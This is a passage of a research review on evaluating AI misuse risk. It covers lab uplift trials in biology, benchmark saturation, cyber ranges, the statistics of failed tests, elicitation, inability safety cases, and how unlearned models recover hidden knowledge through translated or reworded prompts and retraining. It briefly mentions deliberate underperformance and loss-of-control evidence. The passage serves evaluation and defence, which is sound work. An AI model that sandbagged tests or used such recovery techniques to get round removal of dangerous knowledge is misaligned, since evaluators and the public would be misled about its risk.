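Uplift on the main measure was −1.4 points. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

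The strongest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It became significant (80% against 63%, P = 0.025) when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions. But people who stay to the end of a trial are not a random sample of those who started, and the researchers ran several such comparisons without adjusting for how many they ran.

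Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. The model estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The estimate for the core sequence as a whole is also above 1, at 1.32, even though the AI group completed the sequence less often, because the model also uses results from the separate tasks, where the AI group mostly did better. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis they had planned.

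The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. These leads amount to far fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence, because a person who drops out early in a task misses every later step. Still, they suggest that AI helped people get started.

### How large an effect could the trial have detected?

Only nine people completed the core sequence, which leaves little to compare. Given the internet group's five completions, the AI group would have needed at least 13 out of 77 to do significantly better by the test that Hong and colleagues used (a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level). That is a success rate of 17%, about 2.6 times the internet group's 6.6%.

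The organisers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Outsiders were also too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record in prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 12% without AI and 27% with it.

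Given the observed rates, the trial had an estimated 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.64 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value 1.64 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If AI makes completing the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, p₁ is 0.066, p₂ is 0.087, and n is nearly 2,000 people per group. The trial had fewer than 80 per group and cost $1.9 million.

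So the trial is decent evidence against a very large uplift for novices using mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. It would probably have missed a true uplift of five percentage points, which is one more success for every 20 novices.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the disappointing results is tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach techniques such as sterile handling better than text. The AI group lost confidence in its tools between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

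If hands-on skill is the main barrier, models can keep improving at written biology without making novices much more dangerous. But the models may have given poor advice, in which case better models will help novices more.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable way to join them, which a model could in principle work out from the sequences alone. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many of those 56 had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces, and went on to use the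 wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using both the right pieces and a method that could work.

Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 who seemed to have got past the planning stage but 41% of the 29 who really had. The laboratory work was evidently less of a barrier than it had looked, and the advice was more of one. The 41% may overstate how well novices do in the laboratory, though, because people who could sort good advice from bad may also have been better at laboratory work. Without the same count for the internet group, we also can't tell whether the AI group made more mistakes because of the models than they would have made anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these errors and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect future trials to find more uplift, though no trial on this scale has yet tested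 that prediction.

### A trial that was too easy

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study from December 2025 that had the opposite problem. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group finished all three days of work. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the AI group, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for two and three of them, respectively.

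These results are compatible with uplift, but one more or one fewer success in either group would noticeably change them. More importantly, the choice of task limits how much uplift a study can show. If 60% of people succeed without AI, even a perfect assistant can raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.67. The Los Alamos researchers therefore want tasks with high "resolution", meaning tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete. They also acknowledge that experts helped participants who got stuck, which may have made the task look easier than it was.

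Hong and colleagues found that high resolution has its own drawback. When a task is so hard that hardly anyone succeeds even with AI, there are too few successes to compare. They measured intermediate steps partly to get around this problem. The Los Alamos group goes further and recommends replacing formal significance tests with detailed observation of where people go wrong. Observation was useful in the pilot, where it showed that an earlier version of the assistant kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But developers still need a count of successes to determine whether uplift is above or below a limit, because a description of mistakes doesn't measure that.

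### Novices at a desk

Uplift looks much larger on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the most demanding ones. The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

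The accuracy ratio is much higher than the 1.42 found in the laboratory, and the two intervals narrowly miss overlapping. But one study measured accuracy on questions and the other measured completed laboratory tasks, and a ratio of accuracies can easily become large when the comparison group gets very few answers right. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

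Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so the novices had access to better answers than the ones they submitted. Some of the gap between a model's score and a person's success therefore arises before any lab work begins, because users ask poor questions or overrule good advice.

A large planning study found a similar gap between the quality of a model's instructions and how much the model helped people beyond what a search engine did. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, asked people with a little relevant education to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a model and others used an ordinary search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were which.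 By one measure, the model's instructions sometimes matched those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, across the different kinds of weapon. Yet the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans.

The study separates "generative" uplift, where people use the model from the start, from "revisionist" uplift, where they first write a plan without the model and then improve it with the model on another day. The distinction is useful because a model may be better at spotting gaps in a plan than at writing one from scratch. But no group revised its plans without the model, so some of any improvement on the second day may come from the extra time to work.

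### The benchmarks fill up

Written tests of the model alone gave the most alarming results. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, and its questions were meant to be ones people cannot answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. By this measure, a novice in the Active Site laboratory could consult a model about twice as accurate as a specialist.

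The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a newer version of the test and states that this version excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to the report, the test also does not measure whether the model would agree to help, whether the laboratory work would succeed, or how much the model would improve a user's performance.

Other benchmarks leave out more. Ho and Berg reviewed the biology evaluations of eight AI developers in June 2025 and found that the three most common public benchmarks were the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench, a test of research skills. They consider the virology test by far the most informative. In one part of LAB-Bench, for example, the model has to find errors inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could just read the correct protocol.

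Their review also shows how quickly benchmarks saturate, meaning that models score so close to full marks that the test no longer distinguishes between them. In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most public biology benchmarks, but by mid-2025 they were clearly ahead on most of them. Of the three common benchmarks, only the virology test still left room for higher scores. Saturation is a bigger problem when developers rely heavily on the saturated tests. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no such evaluations published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

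One advantage of benchmarks over trials is that anyone can put the same questions to many models. RAND's analyses had covered more than 30 models by the time of the review. By contrast, most developers' own tests cover only their own models, and outsiders often can't tell what those tests measure. For instance, outsiders couldn't tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, although Ho and Berg judged that model broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4.

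Newer benchmarks try to resemble laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026. Its 100 tasks use raw experimental data because existing tests tend to use clean charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while real experiments fail and produce ambiguous images. This may well make the test a better guide to how useful a model is in a laboratory, but the model still works with data that somebody else collected.

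### Do written tests overstate the hazard?

Test scores probably overstated what novices could do with models of mid-2025. The trial's results surprised experts who knew how well the models did on benchmarks, and a member of the trial team, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat as a result. Written tests don't measure manual skill or access to the equipment, materials and infrastructure that an attacker needs. Their questions also use expert language that a beginner would not know how to use.

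Before the trial, however, Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory trials could underestimate uplift, because they are shorter than a real weapons project and the participants are less determined. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to look at. METR (2026) points out that a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it, and people may take months to learn how to get the most out of a new tool. A laboratory trial can also overestimate uplift. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials and tested the steps separately, whereas an attacker would have to obtain everything and put the whole process together.

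The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with a basic university education in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and are better at judging the answers. There are fewer of them than novices, but they start much closer to being able to do harm.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends written tests and simulations (which it calls "evals") without claiming that they measure the hazard itself. It ranks the evidence about biological risk in four tiers:

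1. theoretical arguments, which are cheap but persuade few sceptics;
2. evals, which are repeatable and comparable but only loosely connected to harm;
3. uplift studies in real laboratories, which are the most convincing evidence that people can safely collect;
4. actual attacks and near misses, which everyone hopes never to see.

SecureBio thinks evals belong on the second tier because, unlike trials, they can keep up with new models. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. SecureBio compares evals to test-tube studies in drug development, which scientists run before a clinical trial but don't treat as one.

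SecureBio also argues from cost, putting a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a well-powered trial at millions. The figures in METR's post make the gap look smaller. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, while the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $400,000 and LAB-Bench an estimated $2.9 million, so a benchmark can cost more to build than a trial costs to run. A benchmark saves money mainly because it can be run again on each new model.

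The most promising part of SecureBio's proposal is connecting the tiers. Vaccine researchers look for "correlates of protection", such as an antibody level that predicts whether a person will fall ill, so that they don't have to repeat a large trial for every vaccine. Similarly, researchers could look in the records of an uplift study for the mistakes that decided success or failure, then write test questions about those mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues took a first step when they asked whether newer models still choose the wrong pieces of DNA. METR's compatible suggestion is to run trials perhaps twice a year and use the results to check the benchmarks that developers rely on between trials.

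Researchers have barely begun to link test scores to uplift. To learn how uplift changes with the score, they need several trials with models of different ability, but only one existing trial is large enough, according to SecureBio. Until there are more, a high score on a virology test justifies investigating a model but is a poor basis for estimating how many more people could use it to do harm.

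### Puzzles, practice networks and real targets

A model can carry out many cyber attacks by itself, so evaluators can test much more of the actual activity than they can in biology. They do this in three main settings.

Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles from hacking competitions. The organisers plant a weakness in a small program or website and hide a piece of text behind it, and whoever retrieves the text has solved the puzzle. Scoring is automatic and unambiguous. But the format reveals from the start that an exploitable weakness exists, while a real attacker may search a well-maintained system for weeks without finding one. The puzzles also tend to test one trick at a time, and solutions to old ones circulate online and can end up in a model's training text.

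A cyber range is a practice network of several machines. In a range built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a complete attack on a simulated company network takes 32 steps. The attacker has to keep track of what it has learned and recover from dead ends, which short puzzles hardly test. Suppose, to simplify, that a model has the same chance of succeeding at every step and gets only one try at each. Its chance of completing the attack is then the success rate per step multiplied by itself 32 times:

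| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

On a set of puzzles, 90% and 99% would both look like a test that is nearly saturated. On the range, they separate a model that almost never succeeds from one that usually does. (Real attackers can retry a failed step, which helps weaker models more.)

Ranges are still easier to attack than real networks. A route to the goal always exists, because the designers built one. Unless they also simulate a security team, nobody notices strange activity, locks an account or disconnects a machine, so a model that would be easy to detect can score as well as one that would have gone undetected. An undefended range is a reasonable choice under NIST's rule that a proxy should be no harder than the real task, but success on it is weaker evidence about real attacks than failure is.

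Real systems have defences and irregularities that designers forget to simulate. But testers can attack them only with the owner's permission and must stop before they cause damage. Once the owner has fixed a weakness, nobody can repeat the same test on the next model. Criminal attacks have no such limits, but they have no comparison group either. SecureBio raises this problem for biological attacks, where investigators would struggle to show that AI had been decisive. The same problem applies to a break-in by a competent hacker who happened to use a model. Investigators also cannot study attacks that nobody discovers.

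The best alternative to using a model is also different in cyber. Someone who has a model attack a network on its own might otherwise have used existing hacking software or paid a human. The model's uplift is its success rate minus that of the best alternative, but a cyber range that records only how far the model got doesn't measure the alternative's success rate.

### When does a lower score mean less hazard?

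Models' high scores in biology were a poor guide to what novices could do with them, because knowledge alone was not enough. Low scores can be more informative, because if people need a piece of knowledge to complete a task, a model that lacks it can't supply it. Ho and Berg consider a poor result on the common benchmarks reassuring and a good one highly ambiguous, which is much how Li and colleagues interpret WMDP.

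This reasoning applies to a developer who has lowered a score on purpose only under certain conditions. The first is that the model was helping people before the change. In Active Site's DNA task, 16% of people succeeded with AI and 18% without it. If a developer had removed everything these models knew about assembling DNA, their scores on DNA questions would have fallen sharply, but as far as anyone can tell from the trial, people would have done the task about as well as before. Perfect removal can reduce a model's uplift to zero, but people will still succeed as often as they do without the model, which in this trial was 6.6% of the time for the core sequence.

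The level a model's score falls to matters more than the size of the fall. A model that fell from 43.8% to 30% on the Virology Capabilities Test would lose almost a third of its score and still do better than the average specialist. METR notes that developers could once use biology benchmarks to help rule out risk because models did worse on them than experts did. Nobody yet knows how low a score must be before a novice gains nothing from the model. A small drop may be enough when a task has many steps. In the simplified 32-step attack, lowering the success rate per step from 99% to 95% cuts the chance of overall success from 72% to 19%, but only if the attacker can't get help with the harder steps from another model or a person.

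Finally, the model must really be unable to do what it failed to do in the test. SecureBio accepts a low score as grounds for ruling out a risk only after proper elicitation.

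## How much does a failed test prove?

A low score can rule out a capability only if the test would have detected it. A high score needs much less supporting evidence. If a model breaks into a practice network, the main doubt is whether it cheated, for example by finding a solution file that the designers left behind. If the model fails, it may lack the skill, but the evaluators may also have worded the task badly, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

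How much a failed test proves depends partly on what "capability" means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The framework calls the ability itself "competence" and the display of it "performance". Tests record performance, and evaluators have to infer competence from it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) builds on an older argument by Mahran that a judge who compares two things by what it perceives can establish that they differ, but not that they are the same. By that reasoning, consistently correct answers after unlearning show that the model differs from one that never had the knowledge, while wrong answers show only that these questions don't reveal a difference.

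### What a low score does to the odds

A failed test is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight:

Odds after the test = odds before × P(low score | capability present) / P(low score | capability absent).

In an invented example, evaluators think an unlearned model is as likely to still have a capability as to lack it. Their test misses a hidden capability 40% of the time, and a model without the capability always scores low. Out of 200 such models, 100 would still have the capability, and 40 of those would score low. The 100 models without it would also score low, so 40 of the 140 low scores would come from models that still have the capability. A low score therefore reduces the probability that a model has the capability from 50% to 29%.

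Suppose the evaluators run a second test that also misses 40% of hidden capabilities. If its misses are independent of the first test's, the odds fall to 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 and the probability to 14%. If it misses 70% of the capabilities that the first test missed, the probability is 22%. If both tests fail for the same reason, say because unlearning has disrupted the model's answers to every multiple-choice question in English, the second test misses whatever the first one missed and the probability stays at 29%, so ten tests of the same kind may provide little more evidence than one.

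The starting odds matter too, and even odds are generous to a developer whose base model plainly had the capability. If nine in ten attempts at this sort of unlearning only suppress knowledge, the odds that the capability is still there start at 9 to 1. The same low score reduces them to 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%.

In practice, nobody knows the miss rate. Researchers could estimate it by hiding knowledge in models and counting how often a test finds it, but the estimate may not hold for knowledge hidden in other ways.

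### How many attempts are enough?

Models give different outputs from one run to the next, so even a perfectly designed task can produce a string of failures by chance. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it fails 30 times in a row with probability (1 − p)³⁰. This stays above 5% until p reaches 9.5%. At 95% confidence, then, no success in 30 attempts is compatible with a success rate of almost 10%. (A handy approximation for the limit is three divided by the number of attempts.)

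A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 30 of an evaluator's attempts about one time in five, and the evaluator would then report a score of zero. Someone trying to misuse the same model can also retry, and with 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994).

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate compatible with them | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
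|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

Retrying helps only if the person can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but a novice with 100 different laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which one is right. The calculation also assumes that every attempt is independent and made under the same conditions. A thousand failures with one badly worded prompt show only that the model rarely succeeds with that prompt.

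### Knowledge that appears only in some questions

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, looked for knowledge that unlearned models had kept. They tested two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, on two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. LLMU is a form of reversed training, and RMU, from Li and colleagues, scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text. Doshi and Stickland applied each method to WMDP, and separately to biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set. They tuned the methods until the models scored below 20% on the relevant questions.

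Then they changed how they asked. They translated the questions, replaced technical terms with common words, or put five solved questions from an unrelated subject, such as chemistry or law, in front of the real one. These are the results for Llama:

| Subject and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After, with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 39.6% |
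| Biology, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 37.6% |
| WMDP biology, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% |
| WMDP biology, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, LLMU | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, RMU | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% |

Doshi and Stickland highlight a 1,750% rise in score, from 1.0% to 17.8%, after they translated the cybersecurity questions into Farsi. A model that scores below the 25% expected from guessing must be either picking wrong answers systematically or not answering, and these models often didn't answer. Llama answered about 38% of the cybersecurity questions in Farsi, compared with about 2% in the original English format. When it answered in Farsi, it was right 46.8% of the time, almost exactly its accuracy before unlearning. The questions it answered may have been easier, but a model that had lost its knowledge of cybersecurity should have done little better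 than chance on those too.

After RMU, by contrast, Llama was right on only about 30% of the WMDP biology questions that it answered, both in the original format and with the most effective prompt. Further training on ordinary web text brought the score back to 72.0%, so most of the knowledge was not gone, though an evaluator who had seen only the 30% scores could reasonably have concluded that it was. The survey *SoK* classifies reversed training as a method intended to remove knowledge and RMU as one intended to suppress it, but in this experiment ordinary prompts recovered more after reversed training than after RMU. *SoK* also discusses evidence that many removal methods work like suppression.

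Even models that haven't undergone unlearning are normally somewhat sensitive to how a question is presented. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, cites a finding by Anthropic that changing the option labels from (A) to (1) can move a score by about five percentage points. Unlearning can make a model much more sensitive, because it trains the model on particular forms of the forbidden knowledge.

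*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) measured how the effect of unlearning varies with the form of the question, using facts about 200 famous people, such as the year of Stephen King's birth. One method trained models to reply "I don't know" to direct questions. It lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. Another method, reversed training on ordinary text, lowered it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple-choice questions. The paper's explanation is that the training made "1947" less likely but not the letter "A", which the model can give instead on a multiple-choice question.

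Multiple choice was the more thorough test in this case, but in O'Brien and colleagues' comparison it overstated what the models knew. No single format is safest, so evaluators have to use several.

Ye and colleagues' remedy is to change how the model recognises a name. They redirect "Stephen King" to "Donald Trump", so that a question about King in any format brings up facts about Trump. This should protect better against people who type ordinary questions. But the facts about King may well still be in the weights, so failure across several formats becomes much weaker evidence that they are gone.

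Language can cause a test to miss knowledge, both in how the questions are asked and in how the answers are marked. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, taught two models facts about 40 invented people in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, then unlearned some of the facts in English only. Llama 2, which had been trained mainly on English text, still gave the exact answer to 36% of the questions about those facts in English, 57% in German, and 64% each in Chinese, Russian and Korean.

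The multilingual model Qwen2 seemed to have forgotten far more. It scored 64% in Chinese and zero in the other four languages. But it was answering nearly every question in Chinese, and the marking program compared its words with a reference answer in the language of the question. Its scores in those four languages had also dropped to zero or nearly zero for facts it was supposed to keep, which was a warning sign. Hwang and colleagues recommend marking the meaning of an answer instead of its wording, for instance with another language model.

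### Elicitation

Evaluators try to lower the miss rate through elicitation, which can make a large difference. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the weaknesses of one type in a cybersecurity benchmark. Barnett and Thiergart report that a project called Naptime then gave the same model a better "scaffold", meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. With it, the model exploited 71% of those weaknesses on the first try and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

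The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the usual techniques for drawing out a model's abilities in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025). Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, or give it a command line and internet access. They can generate several answers and keep the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power.

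More detailed advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Its guidance covers question-and-answer tests and asks evaluators to:

- try out ideas on two to five questions, tune prompts and settings on most of the rest, and keep 20–30% unseen for the final score;
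- run each question several times and report the uncertainty;
- record whether the model's safeguards were on or off;
- check that results roughly match published ones, in case the model is running in a degraded form;
- read transcripts, especially of failed runs.

The network calls tuning on the final questions "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Each of Doshi and Stickland's best-prompt scores, for example, is the highest of many, and with enough prompts one will do well partly by luck. When the claim is that a capability is gone, this mistake errs on the side of caution because it makes the model look more capable. For an unlearned model, the most useful item on the list is probably reading the failed runs, which would have shown that Llama was giving no answer and Qwen2 was answering in Chinese.

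### When have evaluators tried hard enough?

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a stopping rule that draws on METR's elicitation guidelines. Evaluators use a set of development tasks to improve the prompts, the scaffold and any extra training, and they stop when they see no more "spurious" failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. A failure is spurious if it has little to do with ability, such as when a tool crashes or the model misreads the required format.

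Diminishing returns are easiest to see when evaluators vary one thing, such as how much text an AI agent may generate while it works. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI and the company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Individual runs still cost only about $10 on average, but evaluators need many tasks and many repeats.

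AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability* (2026), found that the longer a task would take a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs to complete it. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One recent model had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about four hours with 50 million. AISI treats a score as only a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test stops, and it is working to define "minimum informative budgets", at which performance has stopped rising. Its April 2026 tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview didn't reach that point, because performance on its practice networks was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

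Larger budgets don't help everywhere. On a health benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A model that has unlearned a fact might use a large budget to work it out from what it still knows, but nobody in these studies tested that.

A plateau shows that more of the same effort won't help, but someone may still find a better technique. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%, for example, came from a new scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been optimal. They accept, however, that evaluators concerned with misuse need to bring out only as much of the model's potential as an attacker could.

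This gives evaluators a more achievable standard. AISI models attackers by technical skill, subject expertise and computing power. Simple prompts may be enough to represent a novice, but for a sophisticated attacker, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to use the best available methods, including extra training of the model. Evaluators may also have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They lose most of this advantage once the weights are public, because attackers then have the same model and no deadline.

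### The inability argument

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies justify dangerous systems with a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. AI developers can base one on failed tests by arguing that a model that fails the proxy tasks can't cause the harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers were relying mainly on such inability arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected them to need other arguments once their models crossed dangerous thresholds, for instance that safeguards prevent the harm. Unlearning a capability is in effect an attempt to use the inability argument again for a model that has become too capable for it.

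*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of the argument. Slightly condensed, it has five premises:

1. The evaluators have found the ways of causing harm with the model about as well as its users could.
2. A model that can't do the proxy tasks can't carry out any of those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after training to do them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
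5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks while it is in use.

If evaluators were 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the premises were independent, the probability that the whole argument holds would be only 59% (0.9⁵). If the argument failed, the model might still be harmless, but evaluators could no longer conclude that from the failed tests. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities instead.

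The list of harmful plans may be incomplete. In the cyber template, developers examine the easiest known attacks first, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for a model that is weak in general, but unlearning can produce a model that fails at an easy attack because its details were in the forget set and can still help with a harder one. Governments may also keep methods of attack secret, and nobody can write a test for an attack that doesn't exist yet. Goemans and colleagues propose watching for new attacks after release and withdrawing the model if necessary, but a model can't be withdrawn once its weights are public.

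A proxy can fail to track the harm even if the list is complete. In the template's main example, the harm is that a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxies are two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, and the model passes the safety test if it can't raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". That threshold means little unless somebody measures how real non-experts and apprentices do on the same puzzles. Developers under commercial pressure may also choose tasks that their model happens to do badly on.

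Researchers may be unable to test the worst harms realistically. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and found none whose results could be applied to real conditions with high confidence. They warn that evidence may be weak because there is a limit to what researchers can responsibly test, rather than because the capability is absent.

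Training a model on the proxy tasks is a demanding form of elicitation, so failure after training is much stronger evidence that the capability is absent than failure without training. But the training can fail because its examples don't suit the model or because the model learns them without generalising. A state may have better training material than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software weaknesses, and people can't write examples of a skill that no human has. Training on correct solutions is also meant to prevent a model from deliberately underperforming, but it may not always work. Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for these problems by setting the danger threshold conservatively low.

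The premise that the model will stay as it was on the day of the test is perhaps the hardest to defend after unlearning. Users can put the missing documents in the prompt, better scaffolds appear, and the large token budgets that few people can afford today become cheaper. If the weights are open, the argument also has to cover every version people might make by further training, including Doshi and Stickland's, which required only ordinary web pages as training data.

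## Does the capability come back after further training?

Further training is a more demanding test of unlearning than new prompts because it can change how the model responds to a whole subject, while a prompt has to get around the unlearning one question at a time. But training can also reteach what was removed, so a test for relapse has to recover knowledge the model still has without supplying the answers.

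### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. Suppose the World Health Organization could equally well have been founded in 1948 or 1949, and a developer trained a model in each of these two worlds and then made it unlearn the year. If unlearning removed the year, the weights of the two models should differ only through the randomness of training, and nobody could tell from them which year the training text had contained.

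In symbols, Y is the answer to the question, θ stands for the weights after the original training, and U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning. Unlearning fully removes the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A question with two equally likely answers starts with one bit of uncertainty. If someone who studied the weights always chose a year with 90% confidence, and was right 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the weights would contain the other 0.53 bits of information. The information is zero only if studying the weights gives no better chance of choosing the right year than guessing.

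This definition excludes some models that would score zero on a test. If unlearning taught a model to avoid the true year, 1948, the model would always answer 1949, and anyone who knew how the developer had trained it could infer the true year. The definition also applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

No one can check the definition directly, since that would mean training many models in alternative worlds. Deeb and Roger therefore designed a test that approximates the definition.

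### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The test has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are no help in guessing one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out.
2. Split the facts into two groups, T (for training) and V (for validation).
3. Unlearn both groups.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T only.
5. Measure the model's accuracy on V.

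Because the facts in T and V are independent, training the model on T can't teach it V. But the developer applied the same unlearning method to both groups, so training that undoes the unlearning for T may also undo it for V. Any facts in V that the model recovers this way must still have been in its weights.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on the open model Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts. Three covered knowledge from the model's original training ("pretraining"): the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a reduced version of WMDP. To make the WMDP questions independent, they dropped near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill, which cut the biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785. The fourth set was random birthdays for invented people, which they first taught the model. They divided each set into five parts of 157 facts, using four parts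 (628 facts) as T and one as V.

The researchers tried three unlearning methods: RMU; gradient difference, which reverses training while adding a term to protect the retain set; and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences that state wrong answers as facts. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They chose settings at which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set.

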